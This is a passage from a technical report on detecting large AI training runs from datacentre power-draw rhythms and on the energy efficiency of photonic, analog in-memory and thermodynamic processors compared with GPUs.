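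The signal also differs because a GPU working alone has no others to wait for, so its power draw lacks the pause that dominates a large run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that each training step on a single busy A100, an older Nvidia GPU, changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370. A large run can therefore have a much stronger rhythm, but an observer at the fence has to find it among the site's other loads.

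| Measuring point | Readings | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cable of one GPU | 10 million per second | Kind of work, including weight updates |
| GPU's own counters | 1 per second | Kind of work, with help from non-power data |
| Site's incoming supply | About 10 per second | Shared rhythm of a large run |
| Grid sensor | 30 or 60 per second | The same rhythm, if other loads do not mask it |
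| Utility schedules | 1 every 5–15 minutes | Average power |

Kimpson and colleagues tested the site meter in a simulation. In half of the cases, a training run took up 90% of the computing load, and in the other half, inference replaced it. Their program looked for a rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz and followed it as it drifted. It found at least 96% of the training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day, but combining each day's recordings left only 3 in 2,000 simulated days. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

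This result is promising, but it comes from simulated power. The training pattern is Ko and Zhu's model, whose values come from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues created the inference pattern themselves and have not checked it against real traces. A real site might also run synchronized inference, or several medium-sized training jobs instead of one large one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in their survey that a 10-megawatt site has no distinctive power signature from outside, but if the simulation is right, a fast enough meter could find one.

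Grid sensors are fast enough to record the slow power swings of training. Their standard guarantees accuracy up to 2 or 5 Hz, depending on the class of sensor (Chatterjee 2026, *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*). The location of the sensors is a bigger problem. On Dominion's grid, the swing spread over several lines and transformers upstream of the data center, but the nearest power station, a 700-megawatt plant, showed no response. Mishra and colleagues could trace the source because the utility had recorders at nearby substations.

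All these methods require access to electrical measurements. A satellite cannot detect a one-second rhythm in power draw, because the cooling water and metal take far longer than a second to warm up or cool down.

### Smoothing to protect the grid

Regular power swings can damage power stations if they match the natural frequency of a turbine shaft, and can also set off oscillations between distant parts of the grid. NERC rates the danger as high in both likelihood and impact, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. Utilities have started to limit these swings. Southern Company, for example, allows swings of up to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and the reference run would probably exceed that even at the low estimate.

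Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to reduce the power swings. Software can give the GPUs extra calculations during the pauses. This wastes energy, but it slowed the main job by less than 5% in their tests. Nvidia's GB200 can hold each GPU above a minimum power, which used 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power. Batteries in the racks waste much less energy, because they charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips compute.

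Developers already use some of these methods. *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that Oracle tested on real training jobs. Oracle chose software partly because the smoothing hardware built into some Nvidia racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, however, considered the expected life of the GB200's version reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years.

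Smoothing the power draw makes training harder to detect but does not necessarily hide it. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, halving the power swings near the frequency of the training rhythm lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90–100% of the swings at some frequencies lowered it to between 45% and 63%. A large enough battery could make the load measured at the site boundary completely flat, but a meter between the battery and the chips would still record the rhythm.

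Grid rules could therefore both hinder and help detection. Strict limits on power oscillations would remove much of the signal at the largest sites, where it is strongest. In *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, Zhang and Rose (2026) say that ERCOT may need a general rule against oscillations, since load patterns can change with software and studying each site could become impractical. But enforcing such limits requires fast recorders, which would give grid operators better data on any oscillations that remain.

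### Reinforcement learning

The line between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and then uses the scored attempts to update its weights. Its power draw should therefore alternate between the two patterns, or combine them if different chips do the two jobs at the same time. Judging by how Kimpson and colleagues' program works, long stretches of generation could hide the regular steps it looks for. Gargiulo and Kulp's training traces cover several forms of fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, so their 97% accuracy may not apply to it.

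### Whether other hardware would keep the rhythm

What follows is reasoning about how the hardware works, not measurement. The rhythm comes from the training method. Any machine that splits a run among many processors and makes them wait for one another will alternate between computing and exchanging results, whatever its substrate. The size of the swing depends on how much less power the machine uses while it waits:

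swing = IT power × share of power saved while waiting

Lasers in a photonic machine may have to stay on during short pauses to remain stable, as may any heaters that keep the optical parts tuned. A superconducting machine's refrigerators would run continuously. In an analog machine, the memory cells can stop drawing current as soon as the input voltages are off, so the power swing could remain large unless the converters around the cells stay on. The table shows the combined effect of lower total power and a smaller saving. The 30% is Ko and Zhu's figure for GPUs, and the 5% is only an illustration.

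| Hardware for the reference run | IT power (MW) | Saved while waiting | Swing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline digital chips | 174 | 30% | 52 |
| Ten times as efficient | 17.4 | 30% | 5.2 |
| Ten times as efficient, mostly constant load | 17.4 | 5% | 0.9 |

The last machine would meet Southern Company's limit without any smoothing. A meter at the site's fence might still detect a regular 0.9-megawatt swing, but the swing would be much harder to detect from further up the grid.

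New hardware could also change the frequency. Suppose a training step takes 0.7 seconds of computing and 0.3 seconds of exchange. If the processors became ten times as fast and the network stayed the same, the step would take 0.37 seconds and the frequency would rise from 1 Hz to 2.7 Hz. That is outside the range Kimpson and colleagues searched, so an analyst would need to search a wider range and probably use a faster meter.

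Classifiers trained on data from individual GPUs would probably work poorly on non-GPU hardware. They already transfer poorly between consumer and data-center GPUs from the same manufacturer, and an analog chip that updates its weights by changing the conductance of memory cells might not show the brief drop in power draw that Gargiulo and Kulp found so useful for identifying training. Kimpson's method of recording the permitted work first should adapt better because it needs no examples of training on the new hardware, though it does require an inspector with access to the machine.

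## Photonic processors: the energy used around the optical core

A photonic processor saves energy on multiplication, so its effect on a training site's total energy use depends on how much of that energy would otherwise go to multiplication.

### The ceiling on any new processor

Suppose new hardware takes over work that used a share f of a facility's energy, and does that work with k times less. Energy use for the whole facility then falls by a factor of

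total gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

The new hardware leaves a fraction 1 − f of the energy use unchanged, so the total gain cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f), however large k becomes.

In a site full of GPUs, the chips' rated power is 57% (1/1.74) of IT power. If the PUE stays the same, cooling and other building loads fall in proportion to IT power, so f is also 57% for the whole facility.

| Processor's energy falls by a factor of | Facility's energy falls by a factor of | Reference run (MW) |
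|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 210 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 150 |
| 10 | 2.07 | 101 |
| 100 | 2.32 | 91 |
| Unlimited (no energy at all) | 2.35 | 89 |

Most of the possible power savings come from the first tenfold improvement in the processor's efficiency, and increasing that to a hundredfold would save only about another 10 megawatts.

Even 2.35 is too high, because a GPU's rated power includes the high-bandwidth memory in the same package. Lightmatter, a US company that has built a photonic processor, considers the energy used by memory a basic limit. The company's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that memory access and data movement now use at least as much energy in AI work as the computation itself. If arithmetic took half of the GPU's power and photonic hardware replaced only the arithmetic, f would be 29% and the ceiling would be 1.40.

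The ceiling on the facility's gain rises only if the rest of the equipment also becomes more efficient. A tenfold gain would require everything outside the processor to use at least 4.3 times less energy, even if the processor itself used none. Memory is the obvious place to look for savings. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from a separate memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Those figures are for an old generation of chips, and high-bandwidth memory uses less energy, but the gap is still wide. A photonic machine would narrow it if it used each fetched value in many more operations or kept the weights inside the processor.

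Optical links, Lightmatter's current focus, could make networks more efficient. But GPUs can use them too, so a GPU site would also need less power, and photonic processors would have to compete with more efficient GPU systems.

### From digital number to light and back

*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) estimates the power used at each stage between the digital input and the digital output. The table lists these stages in order, with memory added at the end.

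| Stage | What it does | What uses the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Produces steady light | Only about 9–35% of its electricity becomes light |
| Digital-to-analog converter | Turns an input number into a voltage | Each conversion |
| Modulator | Sets the brightness of the light to match the voltage | Its driving circuit |
| Optical circuit | Splits, weakens and combines beams, which multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds the results | Heaters that hold the weights, in some designs |
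| Detector and amplifier | Turn the light into a current and then a larger voltage | About 30 milliwatts per output |
| Analog-to-digital converter | Turns the voltage back into a number | Each conversion |
| Electronic memory | Supplies inputs and weights, and stores results | Each value moved |

The optical circuit itself can use almost no energy, because no transistors switch in it. But in designs that hold each weight with a small heater, each heater draws 2 to 25 milliwatts for as long as the machine is on. An array with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its heaters alone would need 20 to 250 watts. Some materials keep their optical state without power, so designs that use them to hold the weights avoid this constant draw.

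The case for computing with light is strongest for large arrays. An array with N inputs and N outputs performs about 2N² operations in one pass but needs only N converters on each side, so doubling N halves the conversion energy per operation. *Optical Transformers* used this scaling to forecast a 100-fold energy advantage for running large language models on future optical hardware, and more than 8,000-fold for models far larger than today's.

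### Why each extra bit costs so much

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, give formulas for the two kinds of converter:

P_DAC = F_DAC × 2^b_in × s

P_ADC = F_ADC × 2^b_out × s

Here b_in and b_out are the numbers of input and output bits, s is the number of conversions per second, and F is the converter's energy per distinguishable level. A value with b bits can take 2^b levels, so each extra bit doubles the number of levels and the power.

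The laser follows a similar rule:

P_laser = [10^((S + L) / 10) × 2^b_out / η] × [1 / (1 − 0.1^(R / 10))]

S is the signal margin the detector needs and L is the loss along the optical path, both in decibels. Every 10 decibels of loss require ten times as much light. η is the share of the laser's electricity that becomes light, and R, also in decibels, describes how completely the modulator can darken the beam. A modulator that leaks light in its dark state reduces contrast, so the laser must emit more light.

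The factor of 2^b_out in the laser formula comes from noise. The detector and amplifier add a roughly fixed amount of noise to every reading. Doubling the number of levels in the same range halves the gap between them, so the light has to be twice as bright to keep the noise from blurring them. Digital circuits avoid this problem because each wire needs only two levels, 0 and 1. The energy of a digital multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8 to 16 bits takes about four times as much energy. In a photonic processor, the same step would multiply the power of the converters and lasers by 256.

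The component values in Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues' study give an idea of the sums involved. These are the electronics for one input and one output at 8 bits:

| Component | Power at 1 billion samples per second (mW) | Power at 10 billion samples per second (mW) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital-to-analog converter | 4 | 41 |
| Amplifier | 30 | 30 |
| Analog-to-digital converter | 4 | 128 |
| Total | 38 | 199 |

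At the lower speed, an array with 100 inputs and 100 outputs performs 20 trillion operations per second, and these electronics draw 3.8 watts. That limits the array to 5.3 TOPS/W, not counting power for the lasers, weights or memory. An array with eight inputs and eight outputs would be limited to 0.4 TOPS/W. At 16 bits, each converter in the first column would need about a watt.

### Simulated ceilings and a working processor

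Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues used their component values to simulate three photonic designs. They required the output signal to be about 50 times stronger than the noise, which gives roughly the accuracy of a digital system with 8-bit inputs and outputs and 4-bit weights. All three designs reach a limit as the array grows, for different reasons.

Microring banks give each input its own wavelength and apply the weights with tiny ring-shaped light guides, each tuned to one wavelength. The wavelengths must not overlap, so at a billion samples per second, 100 inputs need a range of one terahertz, about what a silicon ring typically offers. At 10 billion samples per second, they would need 10 terahertz, more than the four-terahertz band that optical telecommunications mainly uses.

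Interferometer meshes send light through a long series of adjustable splitters, 101 of them in a mesh with 100 inputs. Each splitter loses only about 5–7% of the light, but after all 101, 0.5% or less is left. The mesh also divides that light among its 100 outputs, so each receives at most about 0.005% of an input's light. Crossbars lose more light than meshes in small arrays, but less at this size. They divide each input among all the outputs and lose light again when they combine the beams, so only 1/N² of an input's light reaches any one output, or 0.01% for N = 100. The total laser power grows as N^2.5 while the number of operations grows as N², so a larger crossbar eventually becomes less efficient.

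The table compares the results with GPUs. The H100 figure is the chip's peak speed divided by 700 watts, its power according to Live in the Future's *A Lab Trained a Billion-Parameter AI Model Using 30 Watts*.

| Processor | Kind of figure | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Rated, 8-bit | 2.8 |
| GPU in a GB200 rack | Rated, 8-bit | 4.2 |
| Lightmatter | Working hardware, 16-bit | 0.81 |
| Microring banks | Simulated ceiling | 15 |
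| Interferometer meshes | Simulated ceiling | 10 |
| Crossbars | Simulated ceiling | 0.4 |

The two highest ceilings are two to five times the GPU figures, but the GPU figures include memory in the package, while the simulated ceilings don't include memory. The ceiling of 15 TOPS/W also looks hard to reach. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues say that microring banks need more than 100 inputs, and weights that hold without power, to pass even 10 TOPS/W. IBM's Hermes, an analog chip without optics, reaches 9.76 TOPS/W in the same comparison.

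Lightmatter's processor is the most useful entry in the table because it has been built. It combines six chips and about a million photonic components in one package. Lightmatter reports 65.5 trillion operations per second from 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, which is close to the table's figure of 0.81 trillion operations per second per watt. If the 78 watts don't already cover the lasers, the lasers would add roughly 5 to 18 watts and lower the efficiency to between 0.68 and 0.79. Light distributes the inputs, but electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the results.

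The photonic processor uses 16-bit numbers, so it should be compared with a GPU's 16-bit speed, which is about half its 8-bit speed. At 16 bits, the H100 achieves 1.4 TOPS/W and the GB200's GPU 2.1. The photonic processor achieves 0.81, so it uses 1.7 to 2.6 times as much energy per operation. The photonic processors needed for the reference run would draw about 360 megawatts, compared with 140 for GB200 GPUs at 16 bits. A training site built from photonic processors would therefore be easier to detect than one built from GPUs.

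Other working processors are much smaller. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete rack-mounted machine whose optical crossbar has nine inputs and three outputs. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir, 2026) argues that four inputs and four outputs are a practical size for one optical unit, because losses in a 16-by-16 mesh would leave about 1.4% of the light. It proposes joining many small units, but small units need the most conversions per operation, which loses much of the advantage of computing with light.

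Jahannia and colleagues also note that the lasers stay on while a photonic processor waits for data. If it does useful work only half the time, it uses twice the laser energy per result. At the reference run's 40% utilization, peak TOPS/W would overstate a photonic machine's efficiency more than a GPU's, because a GPU draws less power while it waits.

### A simulated design that beats the GPU

Zhu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They simulated an eight-core "time-multiplexed crossbar" and found it more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, a GPU of the same generation as those in the GB200 rack. Their model includes the lasers, converters and memory as well as the optical core, and they compared it with the GPU's advertised peak 8-bit performance.

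How can one simulated crossbar beat a B200 when another reaches only 0.4 TOPS/W? The two have little in common besides the name.

| | Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the crossbar holds weights | Adjustable absorbers in the light's path | Fast modulators encode both numbers in each multiplication |
| Size | Up to about 100 × 100 | Eight cores of 8 × 8 |
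| Wavelengths | One is enough | 12 in parallel |
| Samples per second | 1 or 10 billion | 5 billion |
| Precision | 8-bit inputs and outputs, about 4-bit weights | 8-bit |
| Memory energy | Left out | Included |

Small cores keep optical losses low, and the 12 wavelengths let each core do 12 times as much work in the same space. The design also uses each converted value several times within a core, so it needs fewer conversions per operation. These are sensible ways to avoid the other crossbar's problems, and the 0.4 TOPS/W is not evidence of a limit on crossbars in general.

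However, nobody has shown the same result on a complete machine. At full speed, the simulated processor would perform about 61 trillion operations per second, so it would take about 80 of them to match one GPU in a GB200 rack. The study also found that microring banks and interferometer meshes lose much of their efficiency to converters, data movement and control. Energy use rose steeply with precision in all three designs, an effect Zhu and colleagues call a "precision wall".

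*SKYLIGHT* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a second optimistic simulation. It models a stacked photonic core with 144 rows and 256 columns and estimates 342 trillion operations per second at 23.7 TOPS/W, 5.6 times the rated efficiency of a GB200 GPU. The simulated advantage was much smaller on an image classification task, where the core handled 84 images per joule, 1.61 times the 52 that the researchers measured on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. The paper also gives an energy of about 27 millijoules per image, or only 37 images per joule, which would make the core less efficient than the GPU. The two figures for the core may cover different parts of the system.

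The reference run needs about 145 megawatts on GB200 racks. If the 23.7 TOPS/W held for a whole training run, the processors would be 5.6 times as efficient. With everything else unchanged, the ceiling formula gives a gain of 1.9, so the site would need about 77 megawatts.

### Company claims and what they measured

Q.ANT, a German company, sells a photonic processor on a card that fits an ordinary server. Two European supercomputing centres have installed it. Q.ANT advertises up to 90 times lower power consumption per workload in a March company announcement (Photonics Online, *Higher Performance, Less Energy*, 2026), but up to 30 times in its product brochure (Q.ANT, 2026).

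The measurements that accompany these claims compare two generations of Q.ANT's card, and none compares the card with a GPU. At the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, the second generation multiplied matrices 50 times as fast as the first, ran a small image classifier 25 times as fast, and used one-sixth of the energy on typical workloads.

According to the technical data in the same brochure, the card performs 8 billion operations per second and draws 150 watts, or about 0.00005 TOPS/W. An H100 is roughly 26,000 times as efficient in 16-bit arithmetic, the precision Q.ANT supports. Q.ANT's product page lists a target of 100 trillion operations per second for 2028. If the card still drew 150 watts, it would reach 0.67 TOPS/W, about half the H100's efficiency.

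The factor of 30 seems to come from a chart on Q.ANT's product page, which compares 76 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation in the company's optical material with 2,300 in conventional 8-bit electronics. But the whole card uses about 19 million femtojoules per operation. The chart's figure for conventional electronics is also much higher than the roughly 240 femtojoules implied by a GB200 GPU's rated efficiency. If the Q.ANT and GB200 figures count the same kind of operation, the optical element uses about a third as much energy as the GPU, excluding the components around it.

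Energy savings "per workload" can also come from needing fewer operations, as well as from using less energy per operation. Q.ANT argues that its optics compute curved functions directly, so a network needs fewer weights and steps to do the same job. In its example, a network on the photonic card reproduced an image with about 250 million operations, compared with 670 million for an ordinary network on a conventional processor. In this report's terms, that would be a smaller run on equally efficient hardware. Nobody has shown such a saving for a large language model.

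Q.ANT also advertises that its chips need less cooling because they produce no heat. The claim of no heat can be true only of the optical part, since the card as a whole turns all 150 watts it draws into heat.

The British company Lumai claims up to 90% lower energy use for an optical server that runs language models with billions of weights, according to Electronics360's *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time* (2026). GPUs take about 65% of the power of a GB200 server, so replacing only the GPUs could cut the server's energy use by a factor of 2.9 at most. A 90% saving against such a server would also need large savings in memory and the other electronics. Like most work on photonic processors, Lumai's claim concerns running trained models.

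### What training adds

Training takes six operations per weight and token. Two belong to the forward pass through the network, two carry the error back through the layers, and two work out how each weight should change. In its review of training methods, *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* describes a common approach in photonics, which is to do the forward pass on the optical hardware and the rest digitally. If the chips' energy divides in the same proportion as the operations, the optical hardware takes on work that accounts for a third of the chips' 57% share of the facility's energy use, or 19% of the total. The ceiling then drops from 2.35 to 1.24.

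Carrying the error back is awkward for optics because the calculation uses the same weights with rows and columns exchanged, which would require light to travel through a matching path in the other direction. In *Bio-inspired backpropagation-free training for optical neural networks*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider backpropagation, the standard method, fundamentally incompatible with optical systems, because these systems lack such return paths and are very sensitive to manufacturing errors. They propose a method in which each layer learns from its own target. "Fundamentally" may be too strong, since *Integrated Photonic Neural Network with On-Chip Backpropagation Training* (2026) describes a small Nokia Bell Labs chip with optical paths in both directions.

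Weights also change throughout training. Materials that hold a weight without power are attractive for running a finished model, but Jahannia and colleagues give their lifetime as about one million to 100 million writes. Even at 100 million writes, a cell could change only about once every 0.09 seconds during a 100-day run. A large model has far more weights than the optical arrays have cells, so each cell would have to change much more often than that. Heaters have no such limit, but they take 1 to 10 microseconds to settle, during which an array running at a billion samples per second misses 1,000 to 10,000 samples.

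Large batches help because a training run processes many tokens between updates, so a weight can stay in place while many inputs pass through. They don't help when both numbers in a multiplication are new, as happens when the computer works out the weight changes and in attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another. For an interferometer mesh, Zhu and colleagues estimate that just calculating the settings for a new 12-by-12 matrix takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A five-gigahertz optical core would sit idle for 7.5 million cycles in that time. The time-multiplexed crossbar avoids this delay because its modulators can load both numbers quickly, but it needs more conversions.

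Training usually needs more precision than running a finished model. Each update changes a weight by a tiny amount, which is lost to rounding if the allowed values are too far apart. Lightmatter notes that developers now run finished models with as few as 4 bits, which suits photonics well. Going from 4 bits to 8 would multiply converter energy by 16.

Lightmatter reduced this problem in two ways. Its processor gives each block of numbers a shared scale, so a block of small values can still use the full range of the converter. It also amplifies the analog result before conversion, which preserves small differences but can cut off the largest values. With these methods, the processor ran three kinds of already trained network (image classifiers, a language model and a game-playing program) at nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic, without retraining them.

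### Training a billion-weight model with the help of light

The largest optical training experiment used a different method. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 1.07 billion weights on a GPU connected to an optical unit. The work has since appeared in the journal PNAS, as co-author Carron (2026) announced.

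An algorithm called direct feedback alignment replaced part of the backward pass. It multiplies the final error by a fixed random matrix and sends the result to all the layers at once, instead of passing the error from layer to layer. Over time the network's weights adapt so that this crude signal becomes useful. The optical unit performs only the random multiplication. A laser shines on an array of tiny mirrors that encode the error, the light scatters through a cloudy material, and a camera records the pattern. The material acts as the random matrix, so the system doesn't have to store or load one. The GPU does everything else, including the forward pass and the weight updates.

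Wang and colleagues' power meters showed that the optical unit drew 27 watts on average and the computer beside it 474, so the optics accounted for about 5% of the total. Live in the Future's headline, which compares the unit's 30 watts with the H100's 700, leaves out the computer.

The unit's advertised speed of 1,500 trillion operations per second applies to a matrix with about a million inputs and two million outputs. The language model used a far smaller matrix, and the unit's actual rate was about 6 billion operations per second. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the higher figure directly with the speeds of electronic chips. Each multiplication takes four passes through the optics, the inputs can only be −1, 0 or 1, and nobody can choose the values in the matrix.

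Training the language model with the optical unit took about 20 hours, compared with two hours for ordinary backpropagation on the GPU alone. The computer drew only 77 watts while it waited for the optical unit. If it was busy for two hours and waiting for the other 18, the optical version used about three times as much energy in total. The model also learned somewhat more slowly, and its text was poor, mainly because its context was limited to 24 tokens.

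Results were better for networks with very wide layers, which suit the unit's large matrix. Wang and colleagues measured the energy per training example for a network of 100 layers with 4,200 artificial neurons each:

| Training method | Energy per example (J) |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation on the GPU | 26.1 |
| Direct feedback alignment on the GPU | 21.6 |
| Direct feedback alignment with the optical unit | 19.6 |

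More than two-thirds of the 25% total saving comes from the change of algorithm, which needs no optics. Adding the optical unit saved another 9%. The measurements cover a fixed number of steps, so they don't show how much energy each method needs to reach the same quality. A 25% saving on the reference run would reduce the site's power from 210 megawatts to about 158, provided the method could train a frontier model in the same number of steps.

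## Analog in-memory and other experimental processors

Analog in-memory processors save the energy of moving weights by multiplying inside the memory, but, like photonic processors, they need converters for their inputs and results.

### How a memory array multiplies

The array is a grid of wires with memory cells at the crossings. Each weight is stored as a conductance G, which is how easily a cell lets current through. A voltage V on an input wire drives a current of G × V through each cell on it, and the currents add up along each output wire:

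I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + ... + G_N V_N

The output wires each produce one such sum at the same time, so an array of 256 by 256 weights performs 65,536 multiplications in one pass.

IBM's Hermes chip, described in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022), has 64 arrays of this size. Its cells contain a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy, and they keep their state without power. A conductance can't be negative, so each weight takes four cells, two for positive values and two for negative ones. Hermes represents the size of an input by the length of a voltage pulse instead of its height, at one nanosecond per level. It handles the sign separately. The pulse for an 8-bit input therefore lasts up to about 128 nanoseconds, and one for a 16-bit input would last up to about 33 microseconds.

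### What the 9.76 TOPS/W covers

Hermes reaches 9.76 TOPS/W when all its arrays are only multiplying. That figure includes the arrays, the circuits that produce the input pulses and the converters that read the outputs, but not the digital circuits that process results between layers.

It also applies only to a fast, low-precision mode. Le Gallo and colleagues obtained all their accuracy results in a slower mode that measures positive and negative contributions separately. They also measured the energy of two larger tasks with the digital work included, and dividing each task's multiplications and additions by that energy gives the last two rows:

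| Work | Low-precision mode (TOPS/W) | High-precision mode (TOPS/W) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication only | 9.76 | 2.48 |
| One layer of an image classifier, with digital functions | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One step of a caption-writing network, with digital functions | 1.18 | 0.78 |

In the high-precision mode, about two-thirds of the energy goes to work other than multiplication. At 0.60 to 0.78 TOPS/W, the processors for the reference run would draw 370 to 480 megawatts, compared with about 70 megawatts for GB200 GPUs at their rated efficiency. Hermes is a research chip made with an older manufacturing process, so a commercial design should do better. But even the last two rows exclude the energy the test board used to carry results from one layer to the next, and the energy a network of chips would need.

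Each Hermes chip holds 4.2 million weights, so a single copy of a model with 2 trillion weights would need about 480,000 chips. Matching the reference run's peak speed would take 4.6 million chips, even in the low-precision mode.

Other analog chips in Le Gallo and colleagues' comparison range from 5.2 to 121 TOPS/W for multiplication. The 121 TOPS/W chip uses 4-bit inputs and weights and must load larger networks' weights from outside the chip. In 2025, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues still used Hermes as their example of a fully integrated electronic analog processor.

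### Why training is harder than running a finished model

The networks that ran on Hermes were trained in software, with noise added so they would tolerate the chip's errors. Once written to the chip, the weights were about as precise as 3-bit or 4-bit digital ones. That was enough for an image classifier to reach 92.8% accuracy, compared with 93.7% in software. But at that precision, rounding would erase most of the small weight changes made in training.

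An array can handle the backward pass fairly easily, because voltages applied to the output wires produce the required sums on the input wires, although this takes a second set of converters. Calculating and storing the weight changes is harder.

One option is to calculate the weight changes digitally and write them to the array once per training step. That leaves a third of the operations on digital hardware. The facility's energy use could then fall by a factor of at most 1.6, according to the ceiling formula for photonic processors, if the rest of the site stayed the same.

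Writing weights is slow and takes much more energy than reading them. Hermes adjusts a cell with a pulse, measures it, and repeats this up to 30 times. If every weight needed all 30 rounds, rewriting one array would take more than 10 milliseconds, enough time for about 20,000 high-precision multiplications. The strongest pulse would use nearly 90 picojoules at one volt, about 100 times the energy needed to use the weight once. Large batches would spread this time and energy over millions of tokens.

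Wear is harder to avoid. If the reference run processes 80 trillion tokens in a million steps, each weight would change up to a million times, and each change might need several pulses. Jahannia and colleagues put the endurance of materials that hold a weight without power at one million to 100 million writes.

The other option is to calculate the weight changes inside the array. The machine sends pulses along the input and output wires, and a cell changes only where two pulses coincide. This avoids the digital calculation, but it updates the weights after every token instead of every batch. The 4.6 million chips would hold about 10 copies of the model, so each copy would process 8 trillion tokens. If one token in a thousand changed a given cell, the cell would still receive 8 billion pulses, 80 times the upper end of that range. Gentler pulses cause less wear, and some other kinds of cell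 last longer.

Cells also respond unevenly. A pulse up followed by a pulse down should leave a weight unchanged, but the size of each step depends on the cell's conductance at the time. The many random ups and downs during training therefore push each cell towards its "symmetry point", the conductance at which the two steps are equal, and weights drift towards values unrelated to the data.

### The Tiki-Taka algorithms

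In 2020, Tayfun Gokmen and Wilfried Haensch of IBM published Tiki-Taka, a method that uses this drift. It has two arrays for each set of weights. Array A collects recent changes, and array C holds the long-term values.

1. Before training, alternating pulses bring every cell in A to its symmetry point. A reference array stores these conductances, so that A reads as zero there.
2. The network runs forward and backward using the weights in C, sometimes with a small contribution from A.
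3. The resulting changes go to A. Random fluctuations let its cells drift back to zero, while a consistent push in one direction moves them away from it.
4. At intervals, the machine reads one column of A and adds a fraction of it to the same column of C.
5. The process repeats with the next column.

C therefore receives mostly the consistent part of the signal and far fewer opposing pulses. A second version, which Gokmen published in 2021, adds a digital memory between the arrays. This memory adds up readings from A until they are large enough for a full pulse on C. In simulations, this reduced the number of levels a cell needs from thousands to tens. Later versions also correct for errors in the reference array, which would otherwise look like a constant signal.

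These corrections use some of the energy that the analog array saves. The second version needs extra arrays and readings, as well as a digital number for every weight (2 trillion for the example model). Physical tests have used small arrays, and results for larger networks come from simulations.

In one of the largest hardware experiments, Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM used a related method in 2018 to train networks of up to 204,900 weights. Real phase-change cells held the long-term values, while software simulated the capacitors that collected small changes. The networks matched the accuracy of ordinary software training on small image tasks. The team calculated that such hardware could reach about 28 TOPS/W, ten times an H100's rated efficiency, but did not measure this on a complete chip. The example model is about 10 million times larger than their largest network.

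Patel and Singh consider processing in or near memory the most promising near-term way to reduce data movement, but they see it as a complement to GPUs, which remain the main hardware for training.

### Extropic and the factor of 10,000

Thermodynamic chips use electrical noise as part of the computation. Extropic, a US company, builds circuits called pbits that flip randomly between two values. Each pbit's neighbours shift its odds of taking either value, so a grid of pbits settles into patterns that their connections make likely. Training adjusts the connections until these patterns resemble the data.

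Extropic's best-known claim comes from Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. They estimated that such a chip could generate small images of clothing, reduced to black and white, with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU for the same quality. Their design starts from random pixels and cleans up the image in two to eight stages. The energy per image is approximately

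E = T × K × L² × E_cell

where T is the number of stages, K the number of rounds of updates in each stage, and L² the number of pbits. With 8 stages, 250 rounds, a 70-by-70 grid and 2 femtojoules per update, an image takes about 20 nanojoules.

Nobody has measured Extropic's 10,000-fold gain on a complete chip. Jelinčič and colleagues simulated the device on GPUs and measured only the circuit that produces random bits. The rest of the figure rests on estimates for the clock, the wiring between cells and the circuits that set the odds. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) wrongly describes the 10,000 as a result from fabricated hardware. That paper also calculates a theoretical gain of about 10 million for another thermodynamic design.

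The GPU baseline is reasonable for the task. It divides the number of operations by the manufacturer's rated efficiency, which understates a GPU's real energy use. The task is the bigger limitation. For small colour images, Jelinčič and colleagues added an ordinary neural network to translate between images and pbits. This network was a tenth the size of the one needed without pbits, and the total saving fell to roughly a factor of ten.

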